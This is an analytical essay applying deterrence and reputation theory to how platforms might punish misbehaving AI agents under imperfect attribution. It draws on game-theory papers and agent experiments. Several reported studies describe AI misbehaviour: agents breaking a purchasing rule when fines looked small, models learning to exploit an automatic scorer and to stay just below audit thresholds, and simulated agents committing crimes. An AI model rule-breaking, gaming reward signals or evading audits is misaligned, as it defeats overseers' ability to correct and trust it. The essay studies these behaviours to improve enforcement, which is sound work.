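In the model of Baliga and colleagues, the agents do not encourage each other until everyone attacks, and the outcome does not depend on where they started. The paper proves that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies from which no agent would gain by departing alone. In some models of crime waves, by contrast, each extra crime stretches the police further and makes the next crime safer, so the same town can settle at either a low or a high crime rate. Here, suspicion depends mostly on how often agents attack relative to each other. If A and B both double their attack rates from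 20% to 40%, neither becomes less suspect. After the signal pointing to A, A's probability of guilt rises from 50% to 63% and B's from 17% to 21%, because a false alarm has become a less likely explanation.

The proof uses the same idea. Suppose there were two equilibria, and consider the agent whose attack rate rises by the largest proportion from the first to the second. After every signal, that agent would be at least as suspect in the second equilibrium as in the first, so the defender would punish it at least as often. The agent would then have no reason to attack more, which contradicts the assumption that its rate rose.

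An enforcer also can't afford to concentrate entirely on the worst offender. If it blamed every attack on B, A could attack freely.

### When better attribution backfires

Better evidence always helps an enforcer if the agents don't change their behavior, but some improvements increase the number of attacks when agents know about them and respond.

Reducing false alarms is safe because it makes every signal of an attack more convincing and gives agents more reason to hold back, since those that do are less likely to be punished by mistake. In the two-agent example, cutting the false-alarm probability from 5% to 1% raises the probability that A is guilty from 50% to 68% when both agents attack 20% of the time. When B attacks 60% of the time, each agent is 48% likely to be guilty. A defender with y = 0.55 would then punish both, although at most one can be guilty. This can't happen if y is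 below one half, because two suspects can't both be more than 50% likely to have committed the same attack.

A defender also benefits, less obviously, from missing attacks that it would otherwise blame on the wrong agent. In the example, 20% of B's attacks produce a signal pointing to A. The defender doesn't punish B after that signal, so detecting those attacks does nothing to deter B, but it weakens the evidence against A. Suppose that B's attacks produced the signal only 5% of the time, the same rate as when there is no attack, and that the defender missed the rest. A's probability of guilt after the signal would then be 57% however often B attacked, so B's attacks would no longer cast doubt on A's guilt. An enforcer may therefore do better to discard a type of evidence that often points to the wrong agent.

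Detecting more attacks is safe if the newly detected ones point clearly to the culprit, or if the new detector identifies culprits as well as the old one did. It can backfire if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran needs to be 75% sure before it retaliates. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks. One signal points mainly to Israel, and another can come only from a Saudi attack. Israel attacks 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%.

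Iran can then detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. At the old attack rates, only 38% of "Saudi" signals come from Saudi attacks, so Iran stops retaliating after them. Saudi Arabia, no longer facing retaliation, attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks produce the "Israeli" signal, so the probability that Israel is guilty when Iran sees that signal falls from 76% to 62%. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and both countries attack whenever they can.

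An enforcer can also do harm by seeking too much certainty. In a second example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that an attack took place. The evidence is a suspicious server, which appears in three quarters of attacks and gives a false alarm a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25% of the time. American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code makes them certain, but when they see the server without it, they reason that a real attack might well have contained it. At the old attack rate, their confidence then falls from 50% to 40%. The United States retaliates less often on this weaker evidence, and North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%.

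If a platform introduced signed logs for some of its agents' actions, investigators might come to treat any case without a signature as too doubtful to punish, even if the other evidence is as good as before. Offenders would then have a reason to favor actions that the signed logs don't cover.

These results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. A defender that improves its evidence in secret can only gain. A platform could keep a new detector secret for a while, but an operator that runs thousands of agents can learn a lot about it by watching which of them the platform punishes.

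### Committing to a policy in advance

So far, the defender has decided what to do only after seeing the signal. By then, punishment can no longer prevent that attack, so the defender weighs only the benefit of punishing this agent against the risk of a mistake. If it could commit to a policy beforehand, it would also consider the attacks that the policy would prevent. A platform can commit by writing the standard into its terms and automating the response.

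Baliga and colleagues show that when the defender commits to the best such policy, no agent attacks more often than it would without the commitment. The defender punishes more often after at least some signals but may punish less often after others. In their example, a single agent can attack half the time. A strong signal appears after half of attacks and in a sixth of cases without an attack. An ambiguous signal appears a third of the time whether or not there was an attack.

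Without commitment, the agent attacks at every opportunity, and the defender punishes it half the time after either signal. Punishment after the ambiguous signal doesn't deter the agent, since attacking doesn't make that signal more likely. Under the best committed policy, the defender punishes three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. The agent then attacks only when its gain is high, which is half the time. Because attacks are less frequent, the chance of guilt after the ambiguous signal falls from 50% to 25%. Even the most aggressive defender in the example needs to be 40% sure, so it no longer has a reason to punish after that signal.

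Kellogg Insight describes a case in which a general threat of retaliation was of little use. In the early 2000s, intruders copied helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in an operation called Titan Rain. Investigators suspected the Chinese government, but independent Chinese hackers or another country could have been responsible. The United States did not retaliate. Baliga recommends responding very aggressively when the evidence meets the standard, but "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off".

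A committed defender should direct its extra firmness at the agents it can deter most easily, who may not be the most aggressive. Threats are most useful against an agent whose attacks leave clear evidence and whose gain from attacking is usually close to the minimum that would justify the risk. An agent that gains a great deal from every attack will carry on despite a slightly higher risk, though an enforcer may still want to remove it to prevent further harm.

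The available sanctions also affect the number of attacks. In the model, adding a more severe sanction never increases attacks, because the defender uses it only when the evidence is good enough to justify it. Adding a milder one can increase them. For example, a platform that introduces a formal warning may start to issue warnings in doubtful cases where it would previously have suspended the agent. Each mistake then does less harm, but the threat of punishment also deters agents less. The platform could limit this effect by deciding beforehand for which offences a warning is never enough.

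### Claims about strength

An enforcer might try to deter offenders by claiming to be good at punishing them. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies such claims in a game with one attacker and one defender. The defender is either strong or weak at retaliating, and the attacker can't tell which. Before the attacker decides, the defender announces that it is strong or weak. Making the announcement doesn't lower the defender's payoff, and the attacker can't check whether it is true.

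An earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), proves that no equilibrium exists in which the defender always tells the truth. If the attacker believed every announcement, one type of defender would gain by lying, such as a weak one claiming to be strong. Partly truthful announcements can still reduce attacks. In one numerical example, a strong defender always says it is strong, and a weak one falsely claims to be strong 44% of the time. The attack rate is 71.5%, compared with 77.2% in an equilibrium where the announcements carry no information.

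The reduction comes entirely from the admissions of weakness. The attacker attacks 87% of the time after a claim of strength, but only 41% of the time after an admission of weakness. This is because a defender that has claimed to be strong retaliates whatever its evidence shows, so holding back doesn't make the attacker any safer, whereas a defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only when it sees signs of an attack. The example uses a very poor detector, which reports an attack 80% of the time when there is one and 45% of the time when there isn't, but it supports the earlier point that punishment deters only to the extent that innocent agents can expect to avoid it.

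In another example, announcements raise the attack rate from 26% to 73% and still leave the defender slightly better off. With more attacks, it retaliates by mistake less often, and more of the attacks come when it is strong and gains most from retaliating. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". It would usually be a bad outcome for a shared platform, because many of the attacks would hurt agents whose losses the enforcer doesn't count. An enforcer should therefore track the number of offences as well as its own gains and losses.

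Platforms can show what they are capable of more easily than countries can. A country that demonstrates a cyberweapon reveals the flaw the weapon exploits, and its opponent can then fix it. A platform can let outsiders test its detector and publish the error rates, so operators don't have to rely on the platform's own claims, although offenders learn the error rates too.

### Whether AI agents respond to expected penalties

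All of this assumes that agents weigh the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Some language models do, but not reliably.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the agent knew about its enforcement, running each combination 25 times.

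Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, but returned to 100% with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% when the prompt added the smaller fine. Five of the twelve models complied every time with or without that fine. The researchers compare the drop to a study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

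This complicates the case for announcing a policy in advance. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a small expected penalty deters a little, but for agents like Gemini 3 Flash, announcing one can be worse than stating the rule alone. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size and likelihood of fines out of such agents' prompts. That may work for a company instructing its own agent, but a platform can't control what other operators put in their prompts, and its terms are usually public. Any penalty it publishes should be large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule.

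News of actual enforcement had a large effect. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the regulation was stated as a fact instead of a command and the fine was small, and 92% of the time when it also learned that another company had been fined. A user's urgent deadline could outweigh these factors. Under the same wording and small fine, it reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less.

Agents also respond better when they are told the consequences of each choice. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between truthful and distorted reports under two audit rules, one that gave distortion the higher expected payoff and one that gave honesty the higher payoff. When the models saw the expected payoff of each report, they almost always chose the report with the highest one. When they saw only a description of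 the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest payoff. A platform that wants its standard of proof to deter agents should probably tell them what they would lose by committing an offence in a typical case, as well as how the system works.

In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model playing people in several countries committed fewer simulated thefts and assaults when it perceived the legal punishments for them as more severe. This is weaker evidence about deployed agents, because the model was making single decisions in character and may have been reproducing what it had learned about human societies.

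The simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents* is closer to the theory's conditions because its agents could offend repeatedly over two simulated days. Ten agents, all running the same Grok model, could rob or intimidate one another, and victims or witnesses could report them. In one version, the system upheld reports at rates based on Australian crime statistics, which came to 42% of them. In the other, it checked a signed record of every action and upheld 92%. The agents committed 154 crimes over five runs in the first version and 118 in the second.

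One agent, called Anchor, committed 86% of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the punished agent typically committed its next crime within one simulated hour. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as further conflict. The other agents committed 28 crimes under the weaker proof and 11 under the stronger. This drop fits the advice to direct threats at agents that can be deterred, but the agents in the second version had also been told that any reported crime would be proven, and that announcement alone may have caused the drop.

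Agents could also still expect to gain more from crime than they lost. The researchers roughly estimated that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence and that a proven report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even with nearly certain proof, and 34 with the weaker proof. Raising the standard of evidence could not make up for unreported crimes.

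Results from the town cannot show whether agents offend more when an aggressive neighbour is likely to be blamed, because the system never sanctioned one agent for another's crime. Baliga and colleagues also assume that only one agent can attack at a time. Copies of one model may offend together, so the effect may be weaker among them.

### Who bears the cost

A sanction can harm an agent, its operator or neither. In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid the fine, so the agents that responded to it were protecting their employer's money, as an employee might. An agent instructed to pursue something other than money might ignore the same fine.

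In the model, x is the gain from an attack divided by the cost of punishment, so making punishment cheaper raises x. If an operator earns 10 credits from each offence and can replace a banned agent for 2, x is 5. Attacking can't raise the probability of punishment by more than 1, so no detector or standard of proof will deter this operator. The platform has to make bans more expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that the operator forfeits, or block the offence before it happens. In other versions of the simulated town, the system refused every attempted crime, so no standard of proof was needed.

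Punishment can also change a model during training, when its developer adjusts it according to its scores. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against an automatic scorer that they could learn to exploit. The researchers audited a random share of answers and fined those whose scores were much higher than their true quality. They kept the expected fine constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Auditing 20% of answers worked better than auditing 2%, and rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits. Frequent audits may have worked better partly because they improved the feedback, since an audited answer received its true score instead of the inflated one. When the researchers instead audited answers that crossed a fixed threshold, they found early signs that the models were learning to stay just below it. If an enforcer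 publishes its standard of proof, offenders could similarly learn to keep the evidence against them just below that standard.

This kind of learning is available only to whoever trains the model. Suspending a deployed agent doesn't change its underlying model, so the suspension affects later behaviour only if the agent remembers it, the operator changes the agent's instructions, or the developer uses the case in training. Deterrence will therefore often work through the operator, who can compare the costs of many sanctions and is most likely to read the platform's terms.

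If the enforcer is a language model, it may not apply the intended standard. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and four older models could pay to punish somebody for dividing money unfairly. The models punished more often than people did and paid less attention to what it cost them. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split went from 15 to 15 to 16 to 14, and it stayed high for more unequal splits. The experiment left no doubt about who was responsible, so it doesn't show how such models would handle uncertain evidence. But a tendency to punish without much regard to cost would lower the standard of proof in practice. An operator could guard against this by having the model assess only the evidence and leaving the comparison of g with 1 − y to ordinary software.

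## Punishing one agent, the whole group or nobody

After an offence, an enforcer can punish the agent that the evidence points to, everyone who might have done it, or nobody. Group punishment is hard to justify by the standard of proof in Baliga and colleagues' model. If exactly one of five agents is guilty, a penalty on all five punishes four innocent agents, and a defender choosing between punishing all five and punishing nobody should punish only if y is above 0.8. A defender with y = 0.5 would punish A alone when A is 60% likely to be guilty, and nobody when A is 24% likely to be guilty.

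That calculation leaves out deterrence. A group penalty punishes the culprit even if the enforcer can't tell which agent it was, and it gives members a reason to watch and restrain each other. But it also punishes innocent agents, and an agent can no longer protect itself by behaving well. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson analyse this trade-off in law enforcement in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (2007), where the authorities may know which group an offender belongs to but not which member it was. In the five-agent example, the better choice depends mainly on how often the other members offend.

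### Five agents under two rules

Suppose the platform that runs the credit pool works in rounds and uses the same detector as before. Under individual punishment, an agent loses L if the detector names it during the round. Under group punishment, all five agents lose L if the detector catches any offence. No agent can lose more than L in a round, just as a platform can't suspend an agent it has already suspended.

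If B, C, D and E never offend, group punishment adds 0.8L to A's expected penalty for offending, because A escapes only when the detector misses the offence. Individual punishment adds 0.48L, because the detector must also identify the right agent.

Now suppose each of the other four agents offends with probability p. Under group punishment, A's offence affects whether the group is punished only if the detector catches none of the others' offences, so offending adds 0.8(1 − 0.8p)⁴ L to A's expected penalty. Under individual punishment, the detector wrongly names A after 8% of each other agent's offences, so offending adds 0.48(1 − 0.08p)⁴ L.

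| How often each other agent offends | Added by offending, group rule | Added by offending, individual rule | Paid by an agent that holds back, group rule | Paid by an agent that holds back, individual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80L | 0.48L | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of rounds | 0.57L | 0.46L | 0.28L | 0.03L |
| 50% of rounds | 0.10L | 0.41L | 0.87L | 0.15L |
| Every round | 0.001L | 0.34L | nearly L | 0.28L |

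Group punishment deters better as long as each of the other agents offends in less than about 16% of rounds. Above that rate, an agent is so likely to lose L for another agent's offence that its own conduct hardly affects its expected loss. The threshold is lower in larger groups. If 88 agents, the average number per person on Moltbook, shared a group penalty and each of the other 87 offended in 1% of rounds, offending would add only 0.40L to an agent's expected loss.

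Under group punishment, agents can also settle into either of two patterns, one where they all comply and one where they all offend. Suppose overdrawing the pool is worth 0.3L to each of five agents. Individual punishment deters every agent whatever the others do, because offending always adds at least 0.34L to the offender's expected loss. Group punishment deters an agent only while each of the others offends less than about 27% of the time. Above that rate, every agent gains by offending, and the group can get stuck with all five offending and losing L almost every round. Baliga and colleagues' result that there is only one equilibrium doesn't apply here, because in their model only one agent at a time can attack.

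If overdrawing is worth 0.6L instead, individual punishment never deters it, but group punishment does as long as the other agents offend less than about 9% of the time.

One persistent offender is enough to undermine group punishment. If B offends every round, as Anchor nearly did in the simulated town, and C, D and E never do, A's offence adds only 0.16L under group punishment but still adds 0.44L under individual punishment. A platform that wants to use group penalties should therefore remove persistent offenders first, which requires identifying them.

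The rules also differ in how heavily they penalise innocent agents. Suppose A commits 100 offences, each in a separate round, and the other four agents commit none. Group punishment produces 80 penalties for A and 320 for the others, compared with 48 and 32 under individual punishment. The platform could reduce the group penalty to 0.6L, which would deter A as well as an individual penalty of L, but the innocent agents would still lose six times as much in total as under individual punishment.

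A group penalty that deters every agent is still imposed when the detector raises a false alarm. If the detector reports a nonexistent offence in 5% of rounds, five well-behaved agents each lose L in those rounds under the group rule, but only one of them does under the individual rule.

Lifting the limit of one penalty per round would restore deterrence but not fairness. If every agent lost L for each detected offence in the group, offending would always add 0.8L to an agent's expected loss. But an agent that didn't offend would still lose an average of 1.6L a round if the other four each offended half the time.

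### When members can police each other

If nobody else offends, B loses 0.8L on average from A's offence under group punishment and 0.08L under individual punishment, so B would accept a loss up to ten times as large to prevent it. B may still not step in, because C, D and E would benefit just as much and each agent may leave the work to the others. B may also be unable to see what A is doing or to stop it.

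Once A has offended, B avoids the penalty if the offence stays hidden, so the group rule also rewards members for keeping quiet or deleting a log. The platform can weaken this incentive by waiving the penalty for a group that reports an offence promptly and deals with the offender itself.

James Fearon and David Laitin studied a similar arrangement in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). In their model, members of two groups deal with each other but can keep track only of individuals in their own group. Fear can sustain cooperation between the groups if everyone expects a single offence to set all of one group against all of the other. Policing within each group can also sustain cooperation. In that case, the victim's group ignores the offence and expects the offender's group to find and punish the culprit.

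Deterrence through fear of a feud and policing within each group look the same while nobody offends. After an offence, or a mistaken belief that there was one, fear leads to a feud, while internal policing leads to one punishment, imposed by those most likely to know who did it. An enforcer of AI agents would want the second outcome, which requires that group members can see each other's actions, can restrain each other, and lose more from a penalty on the whole group than from policing each other.

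### Price wars in which nobody cheated

Sometimes the members of a group can't punish an individual member, even one they suspect. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) analysed a cartel that has to enforce its own agreement while demand is uncertain. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so when the price drops it can't tell whether a rival overproduced or customers bought less.

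The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time and then restrict output again. They sell identical products in a single market and can adjust only how much they produce, so they cannot punish a suspect alone.

The value of this arrangement to a firm is

V = d/(1 − β) + (m − d)/(1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F)

Here m is the firm's expected profit in a normal period and d is its profit in a period of price war. The firm gives the next period's profit a weight of β relative to this period's. F is the chance in a normal period that the price falls below the trigger, and a price war lasts T − 1 periods. Producing more raises m but also F. The agreement holds if, at the agreed output, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

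When this condition holds, no firm ever cheats. Price wars still happen because demand is sometimes low, and the firms take part even though they know this is the cause. No firm gains by restricting its output alone during a price war, and if the firms started to excuse low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. Green and Porter give an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s. With a 2.5% chance of a trigger each week, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none of them has cheated.

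Five agents that could see only the pool's remaining balance would be in the same position. They could all stop sharing for a few days whenever the pool ran out early, and this might keep each agent to its agreed share even if heavy legitimate use caused every shortage. Frequent group punishments are therefore poor evidence that any agent has taken more than its share. Porter also found that firms do best to give up some profit in normal periods, because this reduces the temptation to cheat and so allows rarer or shorter price wars. A platform could similarly make the agreed shares somewhat more generous.

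### When the evidence can tell offenders apart

Price wars are so wasteful because overproduction by one firm affects the price in exactly the same way as overproduction by another. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) studied games in which offences by different players can be told apart statistically, meaning that no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. If this condition holds for every pair of players and they care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure on its own.

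Evidence that is unreliable in any single case can still be useful, because the pattern of findings depends on who offended. If A offends, the five-agent detector flags A 48% of the time, each other agent 8% of the time and nobody 20% of the time. If B offends, the figures for A and B are swapped. This difference lets the platform move credits between agents instead of relying on a price war, which would destroy value for everyone.

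For example, the platform could fine whichever agent the detector names 10 credits and give 2.5 to each of the others. Each time A offends, A loses 4 credits on average and each innocent agent gains 1. An innocent agent still loses 10 credits whenever the detector names it, but it gains overall across many offences by others. This works only with penalties that the platform can transfer, such as credits or deposits, and not with suspensions. The payments also give agents a reason to want others to be blamed.

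The condition fails when agents share one account and the platform sees only the account's total use. The total is the same whether A or B overdraws by 20 credits, so patience won't help without better records.

### Why large groups need individual sanctions

The theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues holds the number of players fixed as they become increasingly patient. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) let group size, the players' patience and the quality of the information all vary. They assume that each player's actions sometimes go wrong by accident, independently of everyone else's.

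Suppose a platform has 100 agents. An agent that tries to follow a rule breaks it by accident 10% of the time, and one that tries to break it complies by accident 10% of the time. The platform punishes all 100 agents whenever it counts 16 or more violations in a round. If every agent tries to comply, the platform punishes the group in 4.0% of rounds. If one agent tries to break the rule, the figure rises to just 6.5%, because that agent's choice matters only when the other 99 commit exactly 15 violations.

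To deter that agent, the penalty has to be about 40 times its gain from breaking the rule. Agents then lose an average of 1.6 times that gain every round, even when all of them are trying to comply. If the platform instead waited until it counted 21 violations, the penalty would have to be about 1,200 times the gain, and the average loss would still be nearly as large as the gain.

Individual penalties cost compliant agents far less. A fine of 1.25 times the gain from a violation is enough to deter it, and it costs a compliant agent an eighth of that gain per round on average. If the platform can check only a tenth of the agents in each round, it needs a fine ten times as large, but the average cost to compliant agents doesn't change.

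Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that collective incentives fail unless the players' patience, measured by 1/(1 − β), grows exponentially with the size of the group. Without accidents, a single signal that somebody had defected could sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Cooperation also fails under individual sanctions when (1 − β)N/C is large, where N is the number of players and C measures how much information the monitoring provides each round. Random checks of individuals come close to the best that any monitoring can achieve with the same amount of information.

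Their real-world example is Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each producer's sales rather than relying on the threat of a price war among all of them, and those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. The independence assumption may fit copies of one AI model less well, since a single unusual input could make many of them fail at once. A count of violations would then be even weaker evidence of whether anyone had broken the rules deliberately.

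An earlier paper by the same economists, *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (2020), studies populations in which nobody can recognise anyone. Members meet at random, and an unknown number of them are "bad types" that always defect. If an ordinary member always defects too, a population with 11 bad types looks exactly like one with 12. When the two numbers are about equally likely, the others can't severely punish signs of a twelfth bad type without often destroying cooperation in populations that had 12 from the start. The paper proves that, under these conditions, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma almost always defect. A marketplace where agents can discard their names after every deal would be close to this case.

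### Reputations that belong to groups

A group can also suffer for one member's offence without a formal penalty, if outsiders respond by distrusting all its members. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models agents playing the donation game. Each agent knows the individual reputations of its own group's members but judges every outsider by the reputation of the outsider's group. When an agent deals with an outsider, its own group updates the agent's personal reputation, while observers in other groups update the reputation of its whole group.

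Masuda examined all 65,536 combinations of a way of behaving and a set of assessment rules. In some stable combinations, agents cooperate within and between groups. Members then lower their rating of a colleague that refuses to help an outsider from a well-regarded group, because the refusal damages their shared reputation even though it does them no direct harm. In other stable combinations, agents help only their own group, and members see nothing wrong with defecting against outsiders. If everyone must use the same assessment rule for insiders and outsiders, only full cooperation remains stable.

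Cooperation is stable only if br exceeds c, where r is the share of an agent's dealings that are with its own group. If b is 3 and c is 1, more than a third of its dealings must be within the group. Groups in the model are so large that one agent can't change its group's reputation, so a defector loses only the help of its own group's members, which is a small loss if they seldom deal with it. Shopping agents that serve two thousand different customers and are built on the same AI model might share a reputation but deal with each other too rarely to deter defection by withholding help.

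The groups' relative size also matters. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) studied a population divided into a majority and a minority. Agents have individual reputations but can treat insiders and outsiders differently. If the majority defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority doesn't have the same effect on the majority. On a platform where one operator runs most of the agents, whether anyone cooperates may therefore depend on that operator's conduct.

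Stereotyping can also group agents by how they behave. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a rare newcomer that sometimes ignores its partner's own reputation and relies on how well the population's prevailing strategy is regarded overall. The number of combinations of assessment rule and strategy that sustain cooperation rises from 25 without stereotyping to 60 when newcomers always stereotype.

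This supports stereotyping less than it seems to. The additional strategies could already resist agents that always defect, and stereotyping has no effect on those agents because they refuse to help whatever they know about a partner. The added stability is only against rival cooperators. The established agents also keep judging individuals, so the model doesn't show what would happen if everyone stereotyped. Wei and colleagues note an earlier model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which stereotypes could help or hinder cooperation, depending on how reputations spread, and could catch on even when they reduced cooperation.

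People already seem to treat AI systems as one group. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), American participants read about an office assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and its group were to act immorally.

In the experiment with 720 people, the misconduct raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. One AI's misconduct raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while one human's misconduct barely changed the rating of humans (4.05 to 4.15).

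Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, though they did not test this explanation directly. The experiments also used an invented story and didn't measure whether the effect lasted. Still, after an incident, the people who write a platform's rules may react the same way and restrict all AI agents because of one.

### Refusing to help when one member is bad

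When agents can't help one partner without helping the rest, reputation can lead to group punishment even if every agent has its own record. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a three-player public goods game. Each player decides whether to contribute after seeing all three reputations, and an observer then judges the decision.

When the pot doubles and error rates are 2%, 656 combinations of assessment rule and strategy sustain some cooperation. The 128 most successful follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both other players have good reputations. If exactly one of them is bad, a player in good standing should withhold its contribution, and observers should approve of this refusal. When cooperation is less profitable, with the pot growing by only 10%, these 128 are the only combinations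 that remain stable.

The bad player would receive a share of anything in the pot, so the others can't reward each other without rewarding it too. A good player that halts because of the bad one therefore also harms the other good player. If all three contribute 1 credit and the pot doubles, each gains 1, but the two good players both lose that gain if they halt. In the theory, halting is still worthwhile because it stops free riders before they can spread, and because groups with a bad member are rare in a successful population.

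Bad reputations become common if observers misjudge good acts too often. Twelve of the 128 combinations have a tipping point in the share of players with good reputations. Most players keep good reputations above it, but below it the population drifts towards a state in which nearly everyone is regarded as bad and nobody helps. A player with a bad reputation struggles to recover once good players are scarce.

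A simplified calculation, ignoring all other errors, shows how this happens under one of the strictest rules. Let h be the share of players in good standing and m the chance that an observer wrongly condemns a good act. Good players lose their standing at rate hm. A bad player can regain good standing only by contributing in a group where both other players are good, so bad players recover at rate (1 − h)(1 − m)h². The two rates are equal when h(1 − h) = m/(1 − m).

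If observers misjudge 5% of good acts, about 94% of players stay in good standing unless that share falls below about 6%, after which it collapses. If observers misjudge more than 20%, it collapses from any starting point. Under a slightly harsher rule, a good player also loses its standing whenever it meets two bad ones. This raises the tipping point at 5% misjudgement from about 6% to 56%, so a burst of false findings against fewer than half of the players could start a collapse.

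Wei and colleagues find that the tipping point occurs only when observers wrongly condemn good acts much more often than they wrongly approve bad ones. Otherwise, some undeserved approval lets a distrustful population recover. A platform could deliberately allow the same recovery by letting agents regain their standing through good conduct even when most of their partners have bad ratings.

Language models may not apply the principle when they act as observers. The researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of actions in the three-player game, 50 times for each situation, with neutral labels for contributing and refusing. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every situation. When the prompt described rules known to work between two players, or explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation against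 free riders, the models more often approved of refusing to help two bad partners. When only one partner was bad, they approved of refusing in a minority of cases.

Such a judge would punish the wrong agents by the theory's standard. It would lower its rating of a good agent for withholding help from a group with a free rider, and approve of one that kept contributing. Both models date from 2025, and the experiment tested how they judged a very simple game, so an operator would need to repeat the test on any model it planned to use.

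### Sanctions on operators and on models

Suspending all of an operator's agents is closer to punishing one individual than a group if the operator makes the decisions. The operator can read its agents' logs, change their instructions and shut any of them down. It also bears the loss if the platform suspends them all. Of the groups an enforcer could punish, an operator's agents are therefore the most likely to come under effective internal control.

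The size of the penalty should still depend on the number of offences. An operator that already expects a complete ban loses nothing more if its other agents offend. Deducting a charge from a deposit for each proven offence gives the operator a continuing reason to prevent more. The platform could also reduce the charge if the operator identifies and stops the agent responsible, but it should require evidence, because otherwise the operator could blame and shut down any agent it doesn't need.

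The argument for collective punishment is weaker when an operator runs agents for many separate customers. Those customers can't see or restrain each other, so suspending all the agents punishes them for something they couldn't have prevented. The suspension may still push the operator to supervise its service better. For example, if six agents share one login, the platform could suspend it until the operator gives each agent its own. This temporarily harms the innocent agents but lets the platform punish agents individually next time.

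Blocking every copy of a model is harder to defend as a deterrent. Copies that work for different operators usually can't see each other's actions, and only the developer can retrain the model, so the threat is useful mainly if the developer would lose enough business to care. The threat also gives operators a reason to hide which model they use.

If the fault is in the model, blocking every copy until the developer fixes it makes sense as prevention. OpenAI took this kind of measure when it shut down everything that used its research model after the Hugging Face attack. If one operator's instructions caused the offence, blocking copies run by other operators harms those operators' users for no benefit.

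Punishing nobody is the better choice when the evidence doesn't identify the agent responsible and the group's members can't restrain each other. The platform in the five-agent example could still prevent most overdrawing by refusing any request that would take an agent over its agreed share, which wouldn't require deciding who was at fault.

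## When third parties should punish on a faulty shared record

A platform that punishes nobody itself can still publish a record of how each agent has behaved and rely on indirect reciprocity, in which agents refuse to help those with a bad reputation. Most of the agents that refuse to help a cheat will never have dealt with it, so they know about it only from the record, which may be wrong.

Theorists study this with the donation game, in which one agent (the donor) can either help another (the recipient) or do nothing. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. Some versions add a third option, costly punishment, which lowers the donor's payoff by k and the recipient's by s. The platform then rates the donor as good or bad, and every agent sees the same rating.

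### Telling justified refusal from defection

Under the simplest assessment rule, every refusal to help counts as bad behavior. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat therefore saves c but loses the larger b it would have received on its next turn as recipient, so it does better to help the cheat. If every agent does the same, cheats get as much help as anyone else and no agent has a reason to stay honest.

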